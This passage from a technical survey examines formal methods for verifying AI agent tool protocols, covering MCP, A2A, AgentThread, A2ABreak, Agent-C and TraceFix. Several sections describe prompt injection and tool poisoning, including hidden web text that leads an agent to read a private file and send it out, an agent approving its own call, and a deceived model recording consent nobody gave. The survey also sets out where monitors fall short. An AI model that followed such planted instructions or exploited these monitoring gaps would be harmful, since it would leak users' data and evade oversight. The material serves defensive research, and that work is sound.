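P ⊑ P′ when wp(P, f) ≤ wp(P′, f) for every f

Here f can be any function that assigns a non-negative reward to each final state. Yes-or-no outcomes are the special case where every reward is 1 or 0. A program that flips the sign with probability exactly 1/2 refines the example above.

This gives "correct at least 99% of the time" an exact form. If RIGHT and WRONG are the two possible outcomes of a single task, the specification is

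RIGHT 0.99⊕ (RIGHT ⊓ WRONG)

McIver and Morgan put the tolerance for failure into the specification, so refinement either holds or fails. They prefer this to saying that a program refines its specification "with probability 95%". For example, the tolerance may be set so that an agent that succeeds with probability 0.995 refines the specification and one that succeeds with probability 0.98 does not.

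Guarantees of this sort weaken when combined. If one event has probability at least p and another at least q, the strongest general guarantee is that both happen with probability at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative. An agent that keeps each of ten rules with probability 0.99 therefore keeps all ten with probability at least 0.9.

The order of choices also matters. Suppose a forger tampers with one of two invoices, and an agent flips a fair coin to decide which one to check. If the forger has to act before the coin flip, the agent catches the forgery with probability 1/2, whichever invoice the forger picks. If the forger can wait to see which invoice the agent has checked, the probability is zero. A model that assumes the forger acts first, when the forger can in fact wait, will therefore overstate the agent's safety. McIver and Morgan obtain the same two probabilities for a pair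 of assignments, one random and one adversarial.

A specification can also protect the secret of the trays by fixing the probabilities. McIver and Morgan point out that the only refinement of a fair coin is the coin itself. If FREE required a fair coin in place of its internal choice, LEAK would fail the check, because after reading 0 it uses the left tray with probability 1. With the coin, the outsider's view would still be random, which Roscoe's condition forbids, but it would reveal nothing.

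Perfectly fair coins don't exist, so McIver and Morgan specify one that is fair to within 1%. The implementation may again have any bias within that tolerance. For example, it can use the left tray with probability 0.51 when the bit is 0 and 0.49 when it is 1. Each form then reveals only about 0.0003 bits, but an observer who sees many thousands of forms about the same secret could still work it out.

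### Probabilities in protocols with several participants

*Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (Junge, Lee and colleagues, 2027) applies the same mixture of random and worst-case choice to communication protocols. A session type describes which messages a participant sends and receives, and in what order. The paper's tool, Prose, checks session types in which some branches carry probabilities. A branch that depends on data the types do not track becomes a nondeterministic choice, while an explicit coin flip keeps its probability. This can turn a program with infinitely many states into a finite model. The existing model checker PRISM then computes a lower bound on the probability that the session avoids deadlock, or that it keeps making progress. For safety, the tool gives a yes or no answer rather than a bound.

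In their opening example, a worker drives a counter up and down without limit. Each switch to counting down causes a deadlock with probability 0.1, and each switch to counting up ends the session successfully with probability 0.2. The types forget the counter's value, so the analysis has to allow for the worker switching as often as possible. If x is the probability of avoiding deadlock when the next switch is downwards, the worst case satisfies

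x = 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8x)

and so x = 9/14, or about 0.64. The real program may do better, since the counter may not allow so many switches, but it cannot do worse.

Junge and colleagues also handle fairness more selectively than most model checkers. They assume the scheduler treats the participants fairly, but they make no such assumption about internal choices that stand for unknown data. A reviewer agent whose decisions depend on such data may therefore reject every draft, and the bound on progress accounts for this.

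To use such a tool on a language-model agent, the modeller has to supply the probabilities. A coin flip in Prose has the same probability each time, but a language model's probability of asking for approval depends on its whole conversation, parts of which an attacker may have written. A success rate measured on test conversations is an average, and the rate in the attacker's conversation may be far lower. The modeller can safely assign 0.99 to the specification's favourable branch only if the agent asks with at least that probability in every conversation the formal model covers. Without such a bound, the modeller has to keep the choice internal, and the analysis will assume that the agent never asks.

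## What have formal models of agent-tool protocols shown?

Researchers have only recently begun to formally model real agent protocols. In December 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of Model Context Protocol security, still described formal verification in this area as largely open. It suggested writing the protocol's exchanges in a process calculus, the same kind of language as CSP.

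*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) did so three months later. It uses the π-calculus, a formalism related to CSP in which processes can send each other the names of channels, so the connections between them can change during a run. This suits agents that discover their tools while running, whereas a CSP process has a fixed set of events (its alphabet).

The paper compares MCP with Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD), a research framework that Google introduced in 2019 for assistants that book flights or look up the weather. Each service publishes a schema that lists intents, such as *BookFlight*, and the slots the assistant must fill, such as the origin and the date. The assistant reads the schema at run time, so it can use services it was not trained on. Each intent also has a flag, `is_transactional`, for calls that change something permanently. An earlier paper,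 *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026), treats an SGD intent as the functional equivalent of an MCP tool, and required slots as the equivalent of the tool's required inputs. The π-calculus paper aims to prove the equivalence.

### Why compare protocols by bisimulation

The proof uses bisimulation, a relation between processes that can match each other's steps. Two processes P and Q are bisimilar if some relation R contains the pair (P, Q) and every pair in R satisfies this condition:

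if P can perform a and become P′, then Q can perform a and become some Q′ with (P′, Q′) ∈ R

and the same with P and Q exchanged. The intuition, as *Dynamic Logic with Parallel Operator for Verifying Communication Protocols* (2026) explains, is that an external observer cannot tell bisimilar processes apart.

Bisimulation is stricter than having the same traces. SPEC and SPLIT, the two versions of the payment rule, have the same traces, but they are not bisimilar because SPLIT may reach a state in which it cannot match SPEC's *deny*. Even processes with the same failures need not be bisimilar. `approve → STOP ⊓ deny → STOP` has the same failures as a process that may also settle into a state offering both answers, but the first process has no state that matches that one.

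This strictness is useful for translating between protocols, because a translation that loses behaviour is as faulty as one that adds some. But bisimulation would be a poor test of whether an agent stays within its permissions. An agent that always uses one of two permitted payment servers refines its specification but is not bisimilar to it, because bisimulation requires the agent to be capable of everything it is allowed to do.

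### Testing the equivalence proof

Schlapbach defines a translation Φ that turns each intent into a tool with the same name and description, and its slots into the tool's input schema. The main theorem states that every SGD process is bisimilar to its translation. The central step of the proof compares these two runs, where τ is an internal step:

SGD: Intent —*invoke*→ Execute

MCP: Tool —*call*→ Validate —τ→ Execute

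The paper treats *invoke* and *call* as the same event. After that event, the SGD process is at Execute and can perform *execute* immediately, but the MCP process is at Validate and must check the inputs first. The theorem uses strong bisimulation, which matches steps one for one, so these two states cannot be related and the proof fails.

Weak bisimulation would repair this step. *On Generalized Performance Evaluation and Generalized Controller Synthesis* (2026) introduces it alongside the strong version. It lets a process take extra internal steps before and after the event it has to match, so a validation step that always gave the same verdict as SGD would not prevent a match.

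However, the two processes can treat the same request differently. The SGD rule checks only that every required slot has a value, whereas the MCP schema also checks types and permitted values. In one of the paper's examples, a flight's origin must be ZRH, JFK or LHR. If an assistant requests a flight from "XYZ", the SGD process goes ahead and the MCP process returns an error, so neither form of bisimulation relates the two. The theorem would need either a stricter SGD rule or a restriction to valid requests.

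Some of the other gaps look like slips. Φ translates Execute into a process named ToolCall, for which the model has no rule, so the translated process cannot do anything. Φ also has no clause for the process that collects slots, although the theorem covers every SGD process.

A more serious problem is that Φ drops the approval flag. In SGD, a transactional intent may execute only with approval, but the MCP rule has no such condition, so a flight booking that needs approval in SGD runs without it in MCP. This does not affect the proof because approval is a side condition of a rule and produces no event. If *approve* were an event, as it is for the payment agent, MCP could perform ⟨*call*, *execute*⟩ where SGD requires ⟨*invoke*, *approve*, *execute*⟩, and the two would not even have the same traces. Schlapbach later lists the lack of a formal approval protocol among MCP's gaps, which is hard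 to reconcile with the claim that the two are equivalent.

The paper also infers that if language models can use unfamiliar SGD intents, they can use the corresponding MCP tools. This would not follow even if the proof were correct, because bisimulation compares the order of protocol steps, while using an unfamiliar tool depends on how a model interprets the tool's description. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 agent protocols and found that most offer little support for establishing what a message means. Their example is a request to book a flight to Springfield. Current protocols deliver the request correctly but have no built-in way for an agent to ask which Springfield is meant.

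### A round trip that loses information

To close MCP's gaps, Schlapbach proposes an extension, MCP+, which adds fields for a tool's side effects, need for approval, possible failures, summary and dependencies on other tools. The paper claims that MCP+ and SGD can be translated into each other exactly, so that a tool translated to SGD and back would return unchanged. But the side-effects field has four values, and SGD has only one yes-or-no flag to hold them:

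| Side effect in MCP+ | Flag in SGD | Side effect after the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| read | false | read |
| none | false | read |
| write | true | write |
| delete | true | write |

A tool marked "delete" comes back as "write". It still needs approval, because MCP+ requires it for both, but the prompt no longer shows the user that the tool deletes things.

Some tools lose their approval requirement when translated to SGD and back. For example, a tool that reads medical records may require approval because they are confidential. Its side effect is "read", so its SGD flag is false, and the translation back sets its approval requirement to false. MCP+ also keeps MCP's resources, read-only items such as log files, which the paper has already proved SGD cannot express.

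Schlapbach proposes checking the proofs in a proof assistant. This check would probably have found most of these errors, since a proof assistant rejects translations with missing cases and pairs of functions that don't undo each other.

### Approval channels and inert text

The proofs of two of the paper's security theorems are sound, but they establish less than the theorems' names suggest.

One theorem states that approval precedes execution for every tool marked "write" or "delete". The model of such a tool receives a call, waits for a message on a channel named *approval*, and executes only if the message is "true". This guarantees the order, but any process in the model can send on that channel, so the agent can approve its own call. Guaranteeing that the approval came from the user would require the π-calculus operator that restricts a channel to chosen processes.

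The other theorem concerns tool poisoning, in which a malicious server hides instructions for the language model in a tool's description. Schlapbach gives descriptions the type *String* and executable programs the type *Code*. An agent may display a string but not execute it, so Schlapbach concludes that a description cannot inject instructions.

The typing stops a program from running the description as code, but tool poisoning works without that. The language model reads the displayed text and then chooses a well-typed tool call, such as one that sends a password to the attacker. Schlapbach acknowledges that a richer model would have to track the flow of information, and that the result assumes the server fully controls its descriptions, but a malicious server already has that control.

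Tracking information is also difficult here because tool descriptions exist to help the model choose the right tool. A rule that the agent's actions must never depend on a description would forbid this normal use. A workable rule has to specify which influences are acceptable. For example, it could allow a description to affect whether the agent calls that tool but not which other tools it calls.

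### Does MCP lack side-effect flags?

Among the gaps Schlapbach claims to prove is that MCP has no machine-readable flag for side effects. The example is a tool named `delete_user`, whose schema contains only a user ID. But MCP has had such flags since March 2025, in a separate field for annotations that the paper's model of a tool leaves out. A post by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four:

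| Annotation | What it indicates | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | it deals with external entities | true |

A client that follows MCP's defaults treats a tool without annotations as potentially destructive. In this respect, `delete_user` is safer in MCP than in the paper's model.

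A weaker form of the criticism still holds, because the annotations are only hints. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so clients must distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server. MCP+ has the same weakness. Its type rule requires approval for any tool labelled "write" or "delete", but the server supplies the label, so a tool that deletes accounts needs no approval under the rule if it is labelled "read". A label is in effect a very short specification, and somebody still has to show that the tool refines it. Model Context Protocol recommends relying on enforced controls for guarantees, such as a sandbox that gives the tool no way to delete anything.

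### When conforming parts make an unsafe whole

Most agents combine several servers, each with its own specification. Under trace refinement, if every component refines its specification, the whole system provably refines the combined specifications.

Let P have the alphabet A and Q the alphabet B, and let s↾A be the sequence s with every event outside A deleted. For any sequence s of events from the two alphabets,

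s ∈ traces(P ‖ Q) if and only if s↾A ∈ traces(P) and s↾B ∈ traces(Q)

Suppose that P refines S₁ and Q refines S₂, with unchanged alphabets. If s is a trace of P ‖ Q, then

s↾A ∈ traces(P) ⊆ traces(S₁) and s↾B ∈ traces(Q) ⊆ traces(S₂)

So s is also a trace of S₁ ‖ S₂, which proves that

S₁ ‖ S₂ ⊑ P ‖ Q

Computer scientists call this property compositionality. It guarantees nothing beyond S₁ ‖ S₂. If G is a rule for the whole system, somebody must separately check that G ⊑ S₁ ‖ S₂, and this may be false even when both specifications are sensible. Take one server that can fetch web pages and send data, and another that reads local files:

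WEB = fetch → WEB □ send → WEB

FILES = read → FILES

A web page may contain hidden text that tells the agent to read a private file and send it to an attacker. To prevent this, let G forbid *send* once the agent has both fetched a page and read a file. The trace ⟨*fetch*, *read*, *send*⟩ violates G. The web server's part is ⟨*fetch*, *send*⟩ and the file server's part is ⟨*read*⟩, and each is a legitimate use of that server alone. Separate specifications for the two servers therefore can't rule out the forbidden trace when the servers run together, unless one of them forbids a legitimate use.

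The host sees all three events, so it can enforce the rule by running another process alongside the servers:

GUARD = fetch → SEEN □ read → HELD □ send → GUARD

SEEN = fetch → SEEN □ send → SEEN □ read → CLOSED

HELD = read → HELD □ send → HELD □ fetch → CLOSED

CLOSED = read → CLOSED

Once the agent has done both things, in either order, it can only read. CLOSED also blocks *fetch*, because a web address can carry stolen data. The drawback is that if a user asks the agent to compare a web page with a local file and email the result, the email will be blocked.

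This rule closely follows what the developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The Model Context Protocol project likewise concludes from the trifecta that risk depends on which tools a session combines, so annotations on individual tools cannot fully describe that risk.

### AgentThread

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the web-page attack as its running example, taken from a demonstration by security researchers at Snyk Labs. The paper's tool, AgentThread, looks for such failures in published protocols and then tests whether real software has them.

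With machine assistance, AgentThread extracts each rule from a protocol's documents, along with the rule's strength ("must", "should" or "may") and the party it binds. It then compiles the rules into a TLA+ model that includes possible attacker actions, such as planting instructions in a tool's output. A model checker looks for violations of 11 security checks. If the protocol has a software kit that can run the steps that led to a violation, hand-written adapters replay them in the kit.

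The study covers MCP and four other protocols. Agents use Agent2Agent (A2A) to delegate tasks to one another. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) centres on agents' identities, the Agent Communication Protocol manages agents' life cycles, and the Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents.

| What Zheng and colleagues examined | Result |
|---|---|
| 55 combinations of a protocol and a check | 35 failures, 10 passes, 10 not applicable or not checked |
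| 80 tests of kits and reference servers | confirmed 12 of the 35 failures |
| 43 security requirements for pairs of protocols, in 8 models | 30 failures |

A failed check doesn't always mean that someone broke a protocol's rules. The researchers chose the 11 checks, and some protocols don't require everything they test for. A2A, for example, has no rule limiting what an agent may delegate onwards. Zheng and colleagues count a failure as non-conformance only if it contradicts a "must" in the protocol.

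Their clearest case of non-conformance involves the Model Context Protocol (MCP) rule that servers must sanitize tool outputs. Five outputs with planted instructions passed through the reference kit unchanged, and the reference servers for web pages, databases and code repositories also let every planted instruction through. However, the formal result is limited by the vagueness of the rule, which reads in full "Sanitize tool outputs" in MCP's list of duties for servers. Escaping special characters in a database query is an exact operation, but nobody has an equally exact way to remove instructions from English prose. A formal model can record whether sanitizing happened without defining what counts as sanitizing.

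One of the 30 failures of paired protocols starts in MCP and ends in A2A. A planted instruction in an MCP tool's output reaches the program that connects the two protocols. That program then causes an A2A agent to receive more authority than anyone granted it, and neither protocol's log records the whole sequence. Checking each protocol alone finds the unfiltered output in MCP and the missing limit on delegation in A2A, but the extra authority appears only when the two run together.

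These results are compatible with the theorem about traces. The theorem requires a specification for every component, but a program that connects protocols usually has none. Without one, the program counts as a component that may do anything, so the combined specification permits almost anything too. Zheng and colleagues also recorded who was responsible for each security control. In 18 of the 32 gaps they found, a specification assigned the responsibility but the software kit provided no mechanism for it. The programs that connect one protocol to another were not the responsibility of any protocol.

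There is less evidence for the combined failures than for the individual ones. Only nine of the 80 tests concerned combinations, and they covered two of the eight pairings, partly by inspecting source code. The model checker stopped at 12 operations and used small numbers of agents, tools and messages, so a pass covers only runs within those limits. The figures also do not measure how often deployed agents fail.

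*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) presented an earlier version of the method in March. It found 33 violations in individual specifications and ran 42 implementation tests. In five combined models, 20 of 21 security requirements failed. The later study's lower failure rate, 30 of 43, does not show that the protocols improved, because its requirements include 12 checks that a connecting program keeps to its own limits, for example by not inventing credentials. These rates depend heavily on which requirements the researchers choose.

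### Attacks in which everyone follows the rules

A single protocol can be unsafe even if every participant conforms to it. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in A2A. They assumed that every party, including the attacker, obeys all "must" and "should" rules and switches on every optional safeguard. They used a language model to help turn 929 statements from the specification into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for harmful runs.

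They found 11 vulnerabilities. In one, a client adds tasks to another client's conversation, because A2A has no rule tying a conversation to its owner. In another, an agent in the middle of a delegation chain collects the credentials that pass through it, because later agents cannot verify who made the original request. The specification allows all these runs, so refinement cannot exclude them, and fixing them requires changing the specification.

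Experts rejected about a quarter of the method's candidates, giving it a precision of 73.3%. The state machine still helped a great deal. When Lotfi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of the specification, it proposed nine attacks, each of which broke a rule it had overlooked.

### Starting from the whole system

Designers can also begin with the global rule and derive the components from it, as they do with multiparty session types. The designer writes one global protocol, projects it onto each participant to obtain a local type, and checks each program against its local type (*A Synthetic Reconstruction of Multiparty Session Types (with Appendix)*, 2025). ZipperGen applies a similar projection to workflows of language-model agents.

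Some global protocols have no consistent set of local types. For example, two servers that never communicate cannot jointly enforce the rule about *fetch*, *read* and *send*. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (2025) studies whether participants who follow their local types will always stay within the global protocol. When sender and receiver act at the same moment, as in CSP, no algorithm can decide this for every protocol. Tools therefore accept only restricted forms of global protocol, or add messages that give participants the information they need.

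### Recording who controls an event

CSP doesn't specify which participant in an event controls it. The trace ⟨*request*, *approve*, *pay*⟩ shows that an approval occurred, but not that the user gave it. Interface automata, which Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger introduced in 2001, add this information by dividing a component's visible events into inputs, which its environment controls, and outputs, which the component controls. For the payment agent, *approve* and *deny* are inputs, while *request*, *pay* and *report* are outputs. Recent work on agents' commitments, such as *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), cites interface automata.

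The matching relation is a form of alternating refinement, which treats the two sides differently. Leaving internal steps aside, IMPL refines SPEC if at every pair of corresponding states

inputs(SPEC) ⊆ inputs(IMPL) and outputs(IMPL) ⊆ outputs(SPEC)

The agent must accept everything that the specification accepts from the user, and may do only what the specification allows it to do. Applied to variants of the payment agent, this gives different verdicts from CSP's relations:

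| Agent | Trace refinement | Failures refinement | Alternating refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes pays without asking | fails | fails | fails |
| Never accepts *deny* | passes | fails | fails |
| Also accepts *cancel* after an approval | fails | fails | passes |
| Does nothing at all | passes | fails | passes |

An advantage of interface automata is that they let the agent accept *cancel* as an extra input from the user, which CSP forbids unless the specification already mentions it. But the specification doesn't restrict what the agent does after an unexpected input, so the agent might pay twice after *cancel* and still pass. Interface automata assume that the environment never sends an input missing from the specification. That is reasonable between two programs by the same company, but an attacker could send such an input. A specification for an exposed agent should therefore accept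 every input that an attacker could send and define what the agent may do next.

Alternating refinement cannot replace failures refinement, because it makes all outputs optional, so an agent that does nothing passes. A specification that requires payment and a report therefore needs an additional condition that requires progress.

Dividing actions into inputs and outputs would repair Schlapbach's approval theorem. In interface automata, two components that run together cannot share an output, so if *approve* is an output of the user's interface, the agent cannot produce it. The division also helps assign the responsibility that AgentThread found missing. *Fetch*, *read* and *send* are outputs of the host and inputs of the servers, so the host is responsible for not producing a forbidden *send*.

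Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can also express whether a group of participants has a strategy that guarantees an outcome, whatever the others do. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes it as the dominant specification language for tools that verify multi-agent systems. For example, an ATL formula could state that the payment agent's user can always obtain a report without a payment. This is true if the agent follows SPEC and keeps making progress, because the user can deny the request. If the agent never accepts *deny*, the user can avoid the payment only by withholding approval, and then never receives the report.

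If GUARD runs in the host and every route out of the machine appears as *fetch* or *send*, a web page's author and the language model cannot together cause a *send* after the agent has fetched the page and read a private file, whatever the page contains.

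## Does a verified model bind the language model that actually runs?

A model checker needs a finite description of the system, and nobody can supply one for a language model. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and no known method turns these into a process with named events and a manageable number of states. In the payment example, HOST always asks before paying because its definition contains no other path, but a real language model with the same rule in its prompt may occasionally pay without asking.

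The GUARD process blocks *send* after an agent has fetched a web page and read a private file. It does so whatever else led up to the event, so it needs no description of the language model. The same approach works for many other rules, and its guarantees can be worked out in CSP.

### Treating the language model as CHAOS

CSP has a process for a component about which nothing is known. CHAOS may perform or refuse any event at any time:

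CHAOS = STOP ⊓ (□ {e → CHAOS : e ∈ Σ})

This CHAOS never diverges, which fits a language model whose replies have a maximum length. (The CHAOS in the earlier equation about divergence is a different process with the same name.) Its traces are all finite sequences of events, and after each of them it may refuse any set:

traces(CHAOS) = Σ\*

failures(CHAOS) = {(s, X) : s ∈ Σ\*, X ⊆ Σ}

Every process that cannot diverge refines CHAOS. Substitution preserves refinement, so if a system containing CHAOS refines a specification, it still does when a real language model replaces CHAOS.

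Now let M be a monitor, a program that sees each proposed event and blocks those that a rule forbids, and let it share every event with the language model. Two processes that share their whole alphabet can perform a sequence together only if each can perform it alone, so

traces(CHAOS ‖ M) = traces(CHAOS) ∩ traces(M) = Σ\* ∩ traces(M) = traces(M)

The combination has exactly the monitor's traces. For a particular language model L, the same calculation gives traces(L ‖ M) ⊆ traces(M). If M trace-refines SPEC, then L ‖ M does too, whatever L learned in training and whatever text an attacker gives it. The simplest choice for M is SPEC itself, run as a program. We then have to verify only the monitor, which has four states, and not the language model.

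Refusals work out less well. Two processes that share every event refuse together whatever either of them refuses:

failures(CHAOS ‖ M) = {(s, X ∪ Y) : (s, X) ∈ failures(CHAOS), (s, Y) ∈ failures(M)}

CHAOS can refuse all of Σ after any trace. If M has no divergences, its combination with CHAOS therefore has the failure (s, Σ) for every trace s of M, so it can deadlock at any point, including the start. A better monitor would not help, because CHAOS can refuse every event that M might offer. So CHAOS ‖ SPEC trace-refines SPEC but does not failures-refine it.

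Designers can recover some of the lost guarantees by removing events from the language model's alphabet. In the payment example, *approve* and *deny* pass between the user and the host, so the language model need not take part in them. Suppose its alphabet is only {*request*, *pay*, *report*}. After ⟨*request*⟩, SPEC accepts both answers and no other process can block them, so the user can always deny the payment, however badly the language model behaves. If ordinary code in the host also writes the report, the user is certain to get one after a denial. If the host made the approved payment too, the language model would control only when to send a request, and conventional code would handle the rest.

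### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider reached the same boundary in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) without using CSP. He considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system protection mechanisms are monitors of this kind.

Such a monitor observes only one run, so the rule must apply to each run separately. This excludes secrecy, which depends on what the system could have done in other runs. The monitor also cannot allow a forbidden beginning that later steps might correct, because the program may stop before then. The rule must therefore make every continuation of a rejected beginning unacceptable. The monitor must also reject any unacceptable run after finitely many steps.

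Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so a monitor that only halts a program can enforce only safety properties. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except deliver the service. A monitor can enforce this rule, but a seller who takes the money and then does nothing still obeys it. No such monitor can guarantee delivery, just as none can make a language model report after it has paid.

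Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent it, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. The payment agent's 24-hour deadline has the same problem. In CSP, M could enforce the deadline by refusing the 25th *tick*, and the formula traces(CHAOS ‖ M) = traces(M) would still be correct. But no real program could implement M, since it would have to stop time. The derivation therefore applies only if the monitor can block each event it forbids. A monitor could enforce a limit of 24 steps, but not one of 24 hours.

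The monitor must also see every relevant event, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the monitor. One of Schneider's example policies forbids sending messages after reading a file. Whoever writes this rule has to find every way the program can send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". This is practical for an agent with five tools, but harder for an agent with a command line, because it can run any program on the machine and many of those can send data.

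A monitor may reject the step and let the program try another instead of stopping the program. Schneider notes that this option does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. It still matters a great deal for agents, because a language model given the reason its call failed can often find a permitted way to finish the task.

### Agent-C

In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply this to the order of tool calls. Their system, Agent-C, has a small rule language with operators such as *Before* and *After*. One rule for an online shop requires the agent to identify the user by email before looking up an order, and requires the order to belong to that user. A list of past calls isn't enough to check who owns the order, so rules can also query the data behind the tools.

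Agent-C keeps a record τ of the tool calls so far. When the language model proposes a call c, Agent-C translates the rules Ψ and the extended record into logical formulas and gives them to an automatic solver. The call may go ahead only if

τ⌢⟨c⟩ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable

which means that at least one way of continuing the run would obey all the rules. If there is none, Agent-C discards the call before any tool executes it. With an open-weight model it can go back to the start of the call and generate from there. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of attempts, it gives up on the call and puts an error message in the language model's context.

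Agent-C cannot guarantee that a run satisfies an *After* rule, such as one requiring every *open* to have a later *close*. Once the agent has opened a file, the solver accepts any number of other calls as long as *close* remains possible, because the run can still satisfy the rule. If the language model then ends the conversation with the file still open, Agent-C has no call left to block. It marks the run as ending in an error, and the theorem about complete runs covers only those with a safe ending. *Before* rules don't have this gap because they are safety properties.

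Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark on which NOMOS was the gate. It has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline:

| Language model and setting | Runs that obey the rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
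| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

They also wrote 17 hostile tasks for each setting, in which the user tries to get something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the shop runs. With Agent-C, no model did so in either setting.

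The CHAOS derivation predicts the perfect obedience scores, and a language model that chose its calls at random would have achieved them too. The number of completed tasks does depend on the language model, and more than half of the airline tasks remained unfinished in every case. Part of the improvement in completed tasks comes from how they are counted, because a run that finishes the task but breaks a rule does not count as a success. Agent-C turns some of these runs into successes by rejecting the forbidden call and letting the model try again. Going back within a call also worked better than repeating the prompt. With Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of the shop tasks instead of 36.5% and generated about 40% fewer tokens per call. Guarded runs with Qwen3-32B took 44% longer on average than unguarded ones.

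Approval is the weakest part. Some of the policies require the user's explicit consent, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool, `action_confirmed`, that records it in τ. But the language model makes the tool calls that enter τ, so a rule that requires this event shows only that the model called the tool. An attacker who deceived the model could cause it to record consent that nobody gave. NOMOS avoids this by taking approvals only from what the user typed.

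### TraceFix

Agent-C enforces the same rules its guarantee covers. With several agents, a developer may want to verify a whole protocol, including which agents wait for which others, and then leave the agents some freedom in how they carry it out. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the verified properties still hold in that case.

TraceFix starts from a description of a task in plain English. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, lists the agents, the resources that only one agent may use at a time, and the channels through which agents may message each other. Each of these resources has a lock, which an agent must acquire before using the resource. The language model then writes a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that translates into TLA+. Wherever an agent will have to make a decision, the program contains an open choice, and the model checker TLC explores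 every branch.

TLC searches for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread when all the agents have finished. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of steps that led to it. The language model uses this sequence to repair the programs, and TLC checks them again.

In one task, seven agents write a survey article. Four researchers request figures from a data analyst, and a reviewer may send their sections back for revision. In the first version, the analyst stopped work after serving each researcher once. If the reviewer asked for a revision, the researcher requested new figures from the analyst, who had already finished, and waited forever. The reviewer was then waiting for the researcher, and the editor was waiting for the reviewer. TLC found this deadlock at the end of a 97-step sequence. After two repairs, TLC searched all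 7.7 million states and found no violation.

The benchmark has 48 tasks, made up of 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty. Thirty of the protocols (62.5%) passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. On the first attempt, 14 of the 16 easy tasks passed, but only 4 of the 16 hard ones did. Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repairs. All nine tasks that involved only locks passed immediately, including one with seven dining philosophers, so the errors came from messages between agents. Each final check took less than a minute.

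Five of the 29 repairs were made because TLC ran out of time. They allowed fewer waiting messages or simplified how agents retry after a failure. Xia and colleagues warn that such a repair can remove behaviour that the task needs. The simplified protocol is then correct but doesn't do everything it was meant to do.

### What survives when the agents run

After verification, TraceFix copies each agent's PlusCal program word for word into its prompt. A monitor then checks every message and every use of a lock. If E is the set of operations on the declared channels and locks, the monitor permits any sequence in

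E\*

subject to the rule that only one agent can hold a lock at a time. By the CHAOS derivation, the agents are certain to stay within E and never to share a lock. Freedom from deadlock does not carry over, because TLC established it for the PlusCal programs, and nothing forces a language model to follow the program in its prompt.

For example, suppose two agents both need locks A and B, and the verified programs make both acquire A first. If one agent ignores its prompt and acquires B while the other holds A, each then waits for the other's lock. The monitor permits all of these operations.

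To test whether verification still helps, Xia and colleagues ran 15 tasks under the same monitor, each with a protocol that had passed TLC and with one that had failed. Of the 135 runs with unverified protocols, 31.1% ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 14.1% of the 135 runs with verified ones. Average completion of objectives was 72.6% with unverified protocols and 82.1% with verified ones. The difference was largest when the experimenters made tools fail during the run, because the agents then had to retry, and the unverified protocols often had errors in their retry branches.

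One of the failed protocols instructed a developer agent to keep the code repository locked while waiting for the build server, and a testing agent to keep the build server locked while waiting for the repository. TLC found that this circular wait could cause a deadlock. The agents never deadlocked in nine runs, but that was too few runs to rule it out. With two tool failures per run, they met only 70.8% of their objectives, compared with 100% under the repaired protocol.

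A larger experiment compared four ways of running the agents on all 48 tasks, with 432 runs of GPT-5-mini for each:

| How the agents coordinate | Objectives met on average | Runs that met every objective | Runs ending in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt, monitor checks channels and locks | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompt, no such monitor | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
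| A mediator handles all locks and messages for the agents | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Group chat without locks or channels | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest stalls because its agents never took locks themselves, so they could not take them in the wrong order. But it completed barely more than half as many runs as the looser monitor. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt and left objectives unfinished, whereas agents under the monitor could improvise. The payment agent would have the same limitation if its host performed every step after *request*. The user could rely on each step, but only in situations the programmer had foreseen.

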